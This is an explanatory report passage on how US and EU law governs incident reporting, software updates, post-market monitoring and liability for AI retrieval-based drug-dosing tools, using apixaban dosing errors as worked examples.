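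The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 comes with a reporting template, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. If a deployer such as a hospital identifies a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately, which under the draft means within 24 hours (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The exception for devices concerns reports to authorities, so a hospital would arguably still have to tell the provider about a wrong dose.

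Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, so they will reach medical devices with the other high-risk duties on August 2, 2028.

### Why a wrong sentence is hard to report

A nurse can see when an infusion pump stops, but a doctor may not notice when an AI tool gives a wrong answer. Suppose a doctor follows a tool's answer and gives 5 mg of apixaban when the right dose is 2.5 mg, and the patient bleeds a month later. Apixaban can cause bleeding even at the correct dose, and in the drug's main trial about 2% of patients a year had a major bleed. The doctor may reasonably blame the drug and never recheck the tool's answer.

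If she does look, she may not be able to show what went wrong. The tool might give the right dose when she repeats the question, and the original chat may be gone. An omission is even harder to trace because the answer may contain no false sentence to report. If she spots the error in time, she will probably just ignore the answer, and the manufacturer then never learns of a fault that could hurt another patient.

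US law defines a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, which leaves unclear whether an occasional wrong answer counts. If a company specifies that 98% of answers will be correct, it could argue that one wrong answer in fifty is within specification. That argument should not excuse it from reporting a serious injury, because that duty does not depend on a malfunction. The argument is more plausible for near misses, but reporting those could prevent later injuries. A company could avoid the ambiguity by stating in its own procedures that any wrong dose, however rare, is a malfunction.

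### What the FDA's incident database contains

The FDA collects incident reports in a public database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the reports on roughly 950 AI devices and concluded that the system is insufficient for judging the devices' safety and effectiveness. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley and colleagues (2024) judged 108 of 429 reports (25%) to be potentially related to the AI. Another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell.

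The coding system is part of the problem. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted MAUDE reports into the 27 top-level categories of an international scheme, one of which covers software problems, including those of AI systems. At that level, a program that freezes and a program that describes a nonexistent drug interaction fall into the same category. A regulator searching for unsupported statements would probably have to read the free text of each report.

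All three studies used data from August 2024 or earlier, more than a year before the FDA cleared UpDoc, so they describe older kinds of AI. Errors in generated text are probably harder to report. A radiologist can check the original scan for a missed tumour, but a doctor may have no record of the answer she read.

### When a change needs a new review

In the United States, a company with a 510(k) clearance needs a new one for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to its intended use. The company makes this judgement itself and must document it. Under FDA guidance, a software change that only restores the device to its cleared specification normally needs no new submission.

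In the EU, the manufacturer of a class III device needs its notified body's approval before any change that could affect safety or performance. For classes IIa and IIb, the manufacturer must tell the notified body about planned substantial changes to its quality system or its range of devices. In practice, the notified body will also expect to hear about significant changes to a certified product. The MDR's rules on product identifiers are a useful guide to which software changes are significant. They require a new identifier for changes to performance, safety or the interpretation of data, and give new algorithms and database structures as examples.

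From August 2028, the AI Act will also require a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the intended purpose.

No regulator has published a decision on updates to a product quite like the dosing tool. The table applies the general tests to it.

| Change | United States | EU |
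|---|---|---|
| A revised label replaces the old one | Document it | Document it |
| The corpus gains a new kind of source | New submission if the effect could be significant | Consult the notified body |
| The search gets a new embedding model | New submission likely, unless a PCCP covers it | Consult the notified body; class III needs approval first |
| The foundation model changes | New submission likely, unless a PCCP covers it | Consult the notified body; class III needs approval first |
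| The tool starts advising on children as well as adults | New submission | New assessment of the wider purpose |

### What a PCCP can cover

With a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a manufacturer asks the FDA to authorise changes before it makes them. Covington notes that the first plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress gave the agency explicit authority. The FDA first issued its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The guidance is not binding, but companies can use it to see what reviewers will look for.

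The plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews it as part of a 510(k), De Novo or premarket approval submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission if it follows the protocol and documents the results. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes a framework in which changes outside the plan require a focused review or a new submission.

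The FDA wants a PCCP to describe specific changes that the company can test, and the device has to stay within its intended use. "We will update the AI as better models become available" would be too general, and adding paediatric doses would probably take the device outside its intended use.

The MDR has no equivalent. The Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise it would let manufacturers agree such plans with their notified bodies, but the proposal is not law. From 2028, the AI Act will have a partly similar effect, because its definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the provider planned for in the first assessment. Manufacturers will still need any approval that the MDR requires.

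### The corpus

A company can most easily keep routine corpus updates out of the regulatory process by defining the corpus with a rule. For example, it could specify that the tool searches the current FDA-approved label for every anticoagulant and adds revisions within 24 hours. Adding a new label would then keep the product within its specification. If the company instead submitted a fixed list of documents, every addition would technically depart from the specification.

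Updates beyond the rule need more thought because adding preprints or the open web, for example, could lower the quality of every answer. A PCCP could cover named additions, such as a second cardiology society's guidelines, and specify a test that the tool must pass first.

Hospitals often want to add their own protocols to the documents the system searches. The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) allows for changes that differ between sites, so a plan could set out how the company checks a local document before indexing it. Without such a plan, each hospital could end up with a slightly different product, and the published test results would apply to only one version.

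### The search component

Replacing the search component usually affects the whole corpus. If the company changes the embedding model, it must convert every chunk again, and the ranking can change even for questions unrelated to the reason for the upgrade. Changing the chunk size can also split a dosing rule that used to fit in one chunk.

A higher average score can hide new failures. Suppose the old search finds the ketoconazole warning for 96 of 100 test questions and the new one finds it for 97. If the new search fixes three of the old failures but introduces two others, doctors who ask those two questions will get a worse answer than before. The company should therefore compare the versions question by question.

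This kind of change suits a PCCP. The plan could allow a new embedding model if recall on a fixed set of questions does not fall and the tool passes every safety-critical case that the old version passed. Both conditions are specific, and the company can check them without putting patients at risk.

### The foundation model

The foundation model is the hardest part to control because another company usually owns it. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists refusals, content policies, output formats and version control among the things an outside model may influence. If a supplier tightened its rules on overdoses, the emergency version might stop answering questions about reversing apixaban, even though its maker had changed nothing.

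The usual protection is version pinning, which means fixing the product to one dated version of the model. The consultancy Innolitics advises companies to negotiate pinning and notice of changes now. In 2024 it also asked the FDA whether rerunning a test every night would be enough to reveal a supplier's unannounced update. Pinning and nightly testing are both sensible, but pinning stops working when the supplier withdraws the old version. The manufacturer then has to move to a new model, whether or not it has finished its testing.

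A PCCP for this is difficult to write because the next model may not exist yet. The company could instead define the change as a move to any later model from the same supplier that uses the same corpus and instructions and passes a set of tests. This looks defensible for a dosing function with few possible answers. For an open-ended tool, the tests would cover such a small share of the new model's possible answers that the FDA could reasonably insist on a new submission.

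### When an old passage stays in the index

Suppose that on January 4, 2027, the FDA approves a revised apixaban label that adds another drug to the interaction warning. The maker of an FDA-authorised version of the dosing tool adds the new label that night, but its software does not delete the old one.

The two warnings differ by one sentence, so their embeddings are almost identical. For a typical question, the old passage might have a similarity of 0.91 and the new one 0.90. If the tool keeps only the best match, it will use the old passage. If it keeps both, the language model receives both versions, and there may be nothing to indicate which is current.

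A patient who takes the newly listed drug gets the full dose and is hospitalized with a bleed. The doctor checks the citation and finds a genuine FDA label that supports the answer. The answer scores 100% on faithfulness, and only someone who knows about the revision can see the error.

The company learns of the case on Monday, March 1. It must report the case to the FDA by March 31, or by March 8 if it has to act to prevent a substantial risk to the public. If the same thing happened in the EU, the deadline would be March 16, or March 11 if the patient died or nobody had anticipated such harm.

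Deleting the old passage should not require a new submission in the United States, because it restores the tool to its specification. But the deletion is also a correction that reduces a risk to health, so the company must report it to the FDA within 10 working days of starting it, unless the incident report already contains the information. In the EU, the company normally has to tell the authority before making such a correction, except in an emergency. The MDR also requires the company to inform the authority before altering the device during its investigation in a way that could spoil later analysis. The AI Act contains a similar rule, according to Taylor Wessing. The company should therefore save a copy of the whole index before deleting anything.

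It should also find out who else received the old warning. If its logs record the retrieved passages, it can list every answer since January 4 that used the old label and contact the doctors who received those answers. Without those records, it can only send a notice to everyone.

Repeating the original tests might not have revealed the problem. If the company wrote its answer key in 2026, it still lists the old warning as correct, so a tool that uses the old label passes and one that uses the new label may fail. The company has to update the answer key whenever it updates the corpus, preferably from a separate source so that one missed revision does not leave both out of date.

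A retracted paper can be harder to remove than an outdated label, because often no new version replaces it and its findings may remain in reviews and guidelines that cited it. The language model may also have learned the findings in training. A reasonable procedure would be to check retraction notices daily, exclude retracted papers before the search ranks results, and have a person review the documents in the corpus that relied on them.

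### What the FDA asked in 2026

In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA asks how to monitor products like this one. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes the three methods the FDA lists: periodic benchmarking against preset thresholds, clinicians' review of a sample of real questions and answers, and monitoring for drift in the patients, the data or the model.

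Benchmarks and drift monitoring detect different failures. A benchmark can reveal that a supplier has changed the model, because the test questions stay the same, but it will miss a change in what users ask. If doctors begin to use the tool for pregnant patients, drift monitoring might show the shift in questions, and a clinician would then have to judge whether the answers are good.

Clinician review comes closest to measuring harm directly, but it needs large samples. Suppose doctors review 200 random answers a month and the rate of harmful answers doubles from 1% to 2%. The expected number of harmful answers in the sample rises only from two to four. If the company investigates whenever reviewers find four or more, it will have a false alarm about one month in seven while the rate is still 1%. After the rate doubles, it will miss the change in about 43% of months. To detect the doubling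 80% of the time, with false alarms limited to 5%, it would need roughly 800 reviews a month.

Innolitics reports that the FDA has also asked whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. An automated checker could review every answer instead of 200, but it would approve the old apixaban warning if it searched the same outdated index.

The FDA is considering a range of controls for changes, from a record in the company's quality system to FDA authorisation before the update, according to Arnold & Porter. It also wants to know how manufacturers should detect changes that an outside supplier makes. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. A contract can require notice, but a small device company may have little bargaining power over a large supplier. A technical control, such as one that blocks the tool from running on an unrecognised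 model version, works even if the supplier gives no notice, though the tool then stops until someone has tested the new version.

### Would master files solve the supplier problem?

A model supplier could use the FDA's proposed voluntary master file to commit to giving notice of changes and to describe the available audit logs. Innolitics mentions both items, and they are the most useful ones for handling updates. The FDA already runs a master-file programme for devices, so it would not have to create one.

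A file would not mean the model was approved. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the device maker would still have to show independently that its product is safe and effective. Suppliers may welcome this limit because they could support medical products without becoming their sponsors.

The file would help most at the first review, when the FDA needs to understand a model that the device maker cannot inspect. It would help less with later updates, because telling the FDA about a new version does not warn the hospital that uses the tool. A supplier that earns little from medicine could also decline to file at all. The file would be more useful to the FDA if firm update commitments in it could support a broader PCCP, because device makers would then have a reason to choose suppliers that make those commitments.

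### More uncertainty before sale in return for monitoring?

The FDA is considering the paper's most consequential question, whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if it can rely more on monitoring afterwards.

The consultancy Innolitics argues for relying more on monitoring in use and less on studies before sale. A study before sale tests one model version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Monitoring measures the product that people actually use and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics's clients would save money if less testing were required before sale, but it is right that a test of one version is a poor guide to a tool whose corpus changes every week. Delaying a tool's release can also harm patients if their only alternative is no advice.

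If a company launches after less testing, the first patients bear the added risk. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is ten times as high after 300 test cases with no harmful answers as after 3,000. Monitoring can shorten the period of harm but cannot undo harm already done, and it works only if someone recognises the errors.

Lenz doubts that the FDA will follow through. Earlier guidance already allowed data gathered after sale to answer some remaining questions about effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such data. She adds that the ideas for control after sale may require new legal powers. This matters because a company's promise to monitor is worth little if the regulator cannot act when the company breaks it.

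In 2025 the FDA asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, and received more than 100 comments. Healthcare Dive reports that the trade group AdvaMed opposed "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" and thought the existing quality rules were robust enough. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association said that locked models, which do not change by themselves, might need no monitoring after sale. That reasoning does not work for RAG, because a tool with a locked model still gives different answers when its corpus changes and outdated answers when its corpus is not kept up to date.

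Hospitals wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) was sent on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations. Healthcare Dive reports that the association asked for duties on manufacturers, from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance, because some rural hospitals lack the staff. It also wanted incident reports to capture problems specific to AI, such as unstable algorithms and patients who differ from the training data, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Vaidya reports that provider groups took the same position on responsibility in October 2026. Manufacturers are better placed to run the tests, but they cannot do all the monitoring alone because only the hospital knows what happened to the patient.

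Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, told the FDA that faulty AI can cause extra visits, extra tests and confusion, which incident reports rarely capture. Dan Noyes, an AI strategist with a chronic illness, wanted companies to disclose when they update a model. He wrote that for patients "approval is not the finish line — it is the starting line". Their comments support stronger monitoring, but they give no reason to accept weaker evidence before approval.

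Shadow deployment, which hides the tool's answers from doctors, is a partial compromise. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment would provide reliable enough evidence. For the record version, a few months of it could reveal outdated labels and missing weights before any patient depended on the answers, and the FDA could then reasonably accept a smaller study before sale. Accepting a smaller study makes much less sense for the emergency version, because a wrong answer could kill someone before monitoring detected it.

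### Tools outside device law

In the United States, the maker of non-device CDS has no duty under device law to report incidents, run an FDA-compliant quality system, report corrections or seek review of an update, and it has no use for a PCCP. The FDA also does not plan to enforce these duties against a tool under enforcement discretion, so they probably do not affect the literature version or the record version of the dosing tool.

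In the EU, the MDR's requirements for surveillance plans, periodic reports and incident deadlines do not apply to the literature version as long as it gives only general information. Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act do not apply to it either, because it is not high-risk. A hospital that builds a tool under the MDR's in-house exemption must review experience with it and correct problems. The MDR's deadlines for manufacturers do not apply to the hospital, but national law may require reports.

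The FDA's proposed trade would not change this, since it concerns only devices. The American Hospital Association asked the agency to focus its monitoring on higher-risk products and leave decision support aside. A company whose product is non-device CDS can still replace the foundation model overnight for hundreds of thousands of doctors without telling the FDA. A hospital that wants advance notice has to ask for it in the contract.

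## Who is liable when a generated answer harms a patient?

In the United States, a patient who bleeds after a wrong dose will usually sue the doctor who prescribed it and the doctor's hospital. The patient can also try to sue the company that makes the tool, but American courts have decided very little about such claims. An EU directive makes the company easier to sue over products put on the market after December 9, 2026.

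### Two bleeds from one answer

Suppose the 78-year-old man also takes ketoconazole. His doctor in Boston asks the record version for his apixaban dose. It returns "5 mg twice a day" and cites the current FDA label, which contains that dose. It leaves out the instruction, further down the label, to halve the dose for patients on ketoconazole. The doctor opens the citation, sees the dosing rule and prescribes 5 mg. Six weeks later the man has a major bleed.

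A doctor in Berlin gets the same answer, with the same citation, for a similar patient who does not take ketoconazole, and this patient also bleeds. The answer is wrong there too, because the European label sets a dose of 2.5 mg for patients whose kidney function is as poor as his.

Whoever they sue, both men have to connect the bleed to the extra drug, and apixaban causes some bleeds even at the correct dose. An American court normally asks whether the wrong dose more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose the risk of a major bleed is 2% a year at the correct dose and 3% at the double dose. Two of every three patients who bleed on the double dose would then have bled anyway, so the chance that the error caused this bleed is

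(3% − 2%) / 3% ≈ 33%

A claim based only on statistics fails unless the wrong dose at least doubles the risk of bleeding. Otherwise, the patient would need more specific evidence, such as a blood test from the day of the bleed that showed far too much apixaban.

### The doctor

A malpractice claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and an injury caused by the breach. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports that American and German law have both moved away from judging doctors by customary practice and towards judging them by what a competent doctor would do in the circumstances. In the United States, a lay jury usually decides this after hearing rival experts. In Germany, the opinion of a court-appointed expert is often decisive.

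The Boston doctor is in a weak position. American courts generally accept a drug label as evidence of the standard of care, and in some states an unexplained departure from it can be enough to establish negligence. Her lawyer can argue that she checked the source, which is more than many doctors would do, but the warning was in the document she opened.

A clinician who uses an AI tool still makes the decision herself. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts regard AI as an aid in such cases, so carelessly following its bad advice is much like misreading a test result.

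The starting point is similar in Berlin. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* notes that doctors in the EU may choose their methods but must meet a professional standard, and that no such standard exists yet for using AI. A doctor is liable for her own breach of duty, but not automatically for a technical fault in a device. Under the German Civil Code, a gross treatment error shifts the burden of proof to the doctor, who must show that the error did not cause the harm. Prescribing twice the dose on the German label might count as a gross error.

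Doctors may also become responsible for advice they never saw. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, argue that a careful doctor may soon have to ask patients whether a chatbot has advised them about their medicines. They cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medication because of it. Existing rules require clinicians to ask what a patient takes, but do not clearly cover drugs the patient has stopped taking on a chatbot's advice, even though stopping an anticoagulant, for example, may lead to a stroke.

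Some scholars expect the opposite duty as well. If these tools become accurate enough, failing to consult one could itself be negligent.

### How jurors judge a doctor who follows AI

Experiments mostly suggest that following an AI recommendation does not count against doctors in court, although many doctors fear it will. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a short story about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI recommendation and harmed a patient. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians.

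The patient in the story has ovarian cancer, and her hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
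| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

Rejecting standard advice lowered the doctor's score by half to three quarters of a point. When the advice was unusual, whether the doctor accepted or rejected it made no meaningful difference in any group.

This offers the Boston doctor only limited reassurance, because she believed that 5 mg was the standard dose. In the experiment, both the participants and the doctor in the story knew when the AI's dose was unusual. A jury would have to decide whether the Boston doctor should have read further down the label, which the experiment did not test. Participants also judged one short written case alone, without a trial or a discussion with other jurors.

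Two studies of radiologists found that disagreeing with a correct AI is risky. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment with 282 mock jurors. In the story, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a scan that the AI had correctly flagged. Nearly 75% of the jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it. Only 53% did when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. In an earlier experiment by the same group, with cohorts of 652 and 682 people, jurors were harsher on a radiologist when the AI had disagreed. Telling them how often the AI was wrong softened this, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

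Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists are under pressure to go along with AI, because a lawyer can use it against them if they overrule it and are wrong. This pressure is worrying for RAG tools, because the CORA physicians already tended to give up correct answers when a citation seemed to support the tool. A published error rate would help a doctor who overruled the tool explain her decision in court. Deciding before she consults the AI might also help, but that makes little sense when she is only looking up a dose she does not know.

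### The hospital

An American hospital is liable for the negligence of its employees. But many hospital doctors are independent contractors, and a patient who sues the hospital over a contractor's negligence may have to argue that the hospital presented the doctor as its own.

The hospital can also be negligent itself. Courts in many states expect it to provide safe equipment and enforce sensible policies. A hospital might breach that duty by connecting the dosing tool to its records without testing any drug interactions, or by ignoring doctors who complained about missing warnings. A less obvious risk is a setting chosen to save money, such as limiting the search to recent notes. If the ketoconazole prescription was in an older note, the patient's lawyer would ask who chose the limit and why.

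Doctors often accept the blame. In *Doctors' perception on the ethical use of AI-enabled clinical decision support systems*, an interview study in Singapore, 22 doctors (73%) said liability falls on the doctor who follows AI advice on antibiotics. One disagreed because the hospital had told doctors to use the tool. His argument is somewhat persuasive where a hospital builds the tool into every prescription screen and expects it to make doctors work faster.

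### The tool's maker under American law

The patient could sue the company for negligence, which would require showing that it was careless. The patient could also bring a product liability claim, arguing that the design was defective or the warnings were inadequate.

A design claim fits this case fairly well. In many states, the patient must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the harm. Here, the company could have made the tool fetch the label's interaction section for every dosing question. That change would cost little, and a company that tested its product properly would probably have thought of it.

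Product liability is hard to apply to a generated answer because the law developed around physical goods, and courts have often treated software as a service or its output as information. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida held in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a chatbot can be a product for design claims. The ruling covered defects in the app, not the ideas or expressions in its messages. A company that makes a dosing tool would argue that "5 mg twice a day" is expression. The patient would reply that the defect is in the search, which failed to retrieve a relevant warning. The patient's argument is better because the software's purpose is to retrieve relevant passages, but the Florida ruling does not bind other courts.

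A claim over warnings faces a different obstacle, the learned-intermediary doctrine. Under this doctrine, the maker of a drug or device fulfils its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor, who knows the patient and can pass the warning on. Etkin and Joralemon think the doctrine may also protect a company whose AI works behind a clinician. They mention the objection that a doctor cannot be an effective intermediary if she cannot see how the system reached its answer. Complete citations weaken that objection. In the Boston case, the doctor could not pass on a warning that the answer left out, although she could have found it in the label.

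This doctrine covers only failures to warn, so it does not protect manufacturers from liability for a badly designed search. CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) overstates the protection when it criticizes the doctrine for insulating manufacturers while clinicians carry the malpractice risk.

The man at home uses the patient version without a clinician, so the doctrine's rationale does not apply. Etkin and Joralemon note that courts have consistently held manufacturers to a direct duty in such situations. It is still unsettled which legal theory would then apply to an AI developer.

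### How FDA status affects a claim

Since 1976, federal law has barred states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from the FDA's. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that this blocks most damages claims over devices with premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the federal requirements. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims over a device with 510(k) clearance, because that route mainly compares the product with an older one. The law is less clear for De Novo devices, where the outcome may depend on the specific conditions the FDA attaches.

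The emergency version might therefore gain some protection from lawsuits if it went through FDA premarket approval. The record version gets none, because the rule does not apply if it is non-device CDS, and if it is a device under enforcement discretion, the FDA has approved nothing that could displace state law. Staying outside FDA review saves a company the cost of a submission but leaves it fully exposed to state claims.

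Staying outside FDA review is not evidence that the tool is safe, either. The patient's lawyer could fairly point out that no regulator assessed it.

### Cases and settlements so far

The chatbot cases mostly concern young people and mental health. *Garcia*, brought by the mother of a teenager who had killed himself, settled in January 2026 before any appeal court reviewed the ruling. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of another teenager sued for wrongful death. Etkin and Joralemon also report that 42 attorneys general warned AI companies in December 2025 that they could be liable under state law. A month later, Kentucky sued Character Technologies, alleging, among other things, that some of its chatbots had posed as licensed mental-health professionals.

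The closest case to a record assistant is the Texas attorney general's September 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose generative AI summarised patients' charts for hospital staff. The attorney general alleged that the company had advertised misleadingly low error rates, but the case involved no injured patient. Pieces denied wrongdoing. Under the settlement, it must explain how it calculates any accuracy figures it advertises.

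None of these cases concerns a wrong answer from a clinical RAG tool. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review from October 2026, found no established malpractice liability for harm from health information generated by language models. Unreported claims may exist, because most malpractice cases settle outside the public record.

### The model supplier and the publisher

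Suing the foundation-model supplier is harder. Under the usual American rule, a company that sells a component is liable if the component was defective, or if the company took a substantial part in building it into the final product. The Florida court let claims against Google proceed partly on the second ground, because the complaint alleged that Google had helped integrate its models into Character Technologies' app. A supplier that only sells access to a general model has a stronger defence.

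Liability would depend largely on whether the model received the ketoconazole warning. If the search never fetched it, the model could not have used it, and the fault lies with the tool's maker. If the warning was in the prompt and the model did not use it, the model's supplier looks more responsible, though it can argue that every language model sometimes fails in this way and that the tool's maker should have checked the output. The patient cannot tell which happened without the tool's logs.

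The label's publisher has the best defence, because the drug company wrote a correct label, the FDA approved it, and the tool quoted it incompletely. In the United States, a publisher is usually not liable even when its text is wrong. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected claims by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court held that product liability did not extend to the ideas in a book.

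European law is similar. An Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice hurt her foot. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that the error did not make the newspaper a defective product.

These rulings offer a dosing company only weak support, because a newspaper just carries advice to the reader, while the dosing tool searches, selects and writes. Section 230, the American law that protects online services from liability for other people's content, might cover a label that the tool displays, but it is hard to argue that a sentence the company's own model wrote is someone else's content.

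### Terms that shift the risk to users

AI companies also try to reduce their liability by contract. According to *Shadow AI in Consumer Health* (2026), OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT prohibit users from treating the output as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. Users must check that the output is accurate and suitable, and they use it at their sole risk. The terms also contain an indemnity, a promise to cover OpenAI's losses from certain claims.

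Such terms bind only the people who accept them. Even if a doctor or hospital agreed to similar terms for the dosing tool, the man who bled did not, so he can still sue the company. The terms may then determine who finally pays. A hospital that agreed to a broad indemnity could have to reimburse the company even if it proves the tool was defective.

The patient version differs because the patient himself clicked "accept". In *Garcia*, the court let the claim that the chatbot was a product proceed despite the company's disclaimers. American courts are often reluctant to enforce waivers for personal injury, but this varies by state.

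### What changes in the EU on December 9

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability rules. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill to do so in December 2025. A directive does not by itself create duties between private parties, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline would have to rely on the older national law. Courts there must still interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

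The directive covers products that reach the market after that date, and the 1985 rules still govern older ones. If a tool changes every week, lawyers will probably argue about which version the patient's doctor used and whether that version was a new product.

Liability under the directive is strict, so the patient does not have to show that the company was careless. He must show a defect, an injury and a causal link. The main changes for the Berlin case are these:

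- Software is a product, whether it runs on a hospital's computers or online.
- The company remains liable for defects that arise after sale from updates under its control, or from a missing update that safety required.
- A court can order the company to disclose evidence if the patient has made a plausible case.
- In some circumstances the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, unless the company proves otherwise.

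The directive applies whether or not a tool is a medical device. It covers both the record version and the literature version, even though the Medical Device Regulation probably does not cover the literature version. A hospital that builds a tool for its own use can count as its manufacturer.

The Berlin patient could argue that a dosing tool sold in Germany is defective if it relies on the American label. The court must presume a defect if he shows that the tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, and the MDR's requirements may count as such rules. It must also presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose evidence the court has ordered it to disclose. Once he has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused his injury if such defects typically cause that kind of injury, as too much anticoagulant typically causes bleeding. The company would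 then have to argue that he would probably have bled anyway.

Another rule helps patients in technically very complex cases. If a defect or causal link remains excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the patient need only show that it is likely. *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence* describes the reform as removing the need to prove a specific algorithmic defect. That is roughly right where a presumption applies, but the patient must still show more than a bad outcome.

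If EU law requires a product to keep logs, the preamble gives missing logs as an example of a breach that can lead a court to presume the product was defective. From August 2028, when the AI Act's logging duty reaches medical devices, a company that does not save the passages its system retrieves will therefore find it harder to defend itself in court.

If the doctor was also careless, the company still owes the patient full compensation. It can try to recover part of the money from the doctor or hospital under national law, but it cannot use its terms of service to exclude or limit what it owes the patient. The directive also allows a claim against the maker of a defective component, such as a foundation model, but that maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished tool. Free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company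 that builds it into a commercial tool is liable for defects in that tool.

Text by itself is still not a product under the new directive, whose preamble excludes information such as the content of an e-book. This exclusion protects the publisher, and the dosing company may claim it for its answers too. A court should reject that claim where the software failed to do what it was meant to do, but no court has ruled on the new directive yet.

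In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, such as those against a hospital. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI and link a defendant's fault to the system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National law therefore still governs claims against doctors and hospitals, and a patient may now find it easier to sue the software company than the doctor.

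### Who should answer?

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, adopted a policy on AI in April 2024. Under the policy, a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. The policy is advice to the boards and does not decide lawsuits. A board can suspend a doctor's licence but cannot award damages. It also has no power over software companies, so if doctors could blame the tool, it could hold no one responsible.

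The provider groups that wrote to the FDA in October 2026 wanted developers to be liable instead, Vaidya reports. The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, wants the law to apportion liability and to limit what physicians owe for AI errors. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the association, told TechNation that placing all liability on the end user "seems misguided". These groups have a financial interest, because their members pay malpractice premiums. Developers, who have the opposite interest, can argue that only the doctor examines the patient.

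A more useful question is who can detect an error, and how much time that would take. As an invented example, suppose doctors ask the tool 100,000 dosing questions a year, and reading a drug label's interaction section takes three minutes. Checking every answer would take doctors 5,000 hours a year. The company might need 200 hours, once, to make the tool fetch that section automatically and to test the change. The company's work would have to take more than 25 times as long to exceed one year of the doctors' checking.

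Other errors are cheaper for someone else to catch.

| Error | Who can catch it most cheaply |
|---|---|
| The tool omits an interaction warning that is in the label | The tool's maker, with one test that protects every user |
| The tool cites the label from the wrong country | The tool's maker, with a filter |
| A new model version handles doses differently | The supplier, by announcing the change, and the maker, by testing it |
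| The hospital's search settings hide older prescriptions | The hospital |
| The patient takes a drug that is not in his chart | The doctor, by asking him |
| The cited passage plainly contradicts the answer | The doctor, by reading it |

The medical boards' view suits the last two rows but not the first two, because a doctor can detect the errors in the first two only by repeating the work the tool was meant to do for her. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes an experiment in which wrong AI classifications influenced most physicians' treatment decisions, whatever the physicians thought of AI. Threatening doctors with liability may therefore not make them much better at noticing such errors.

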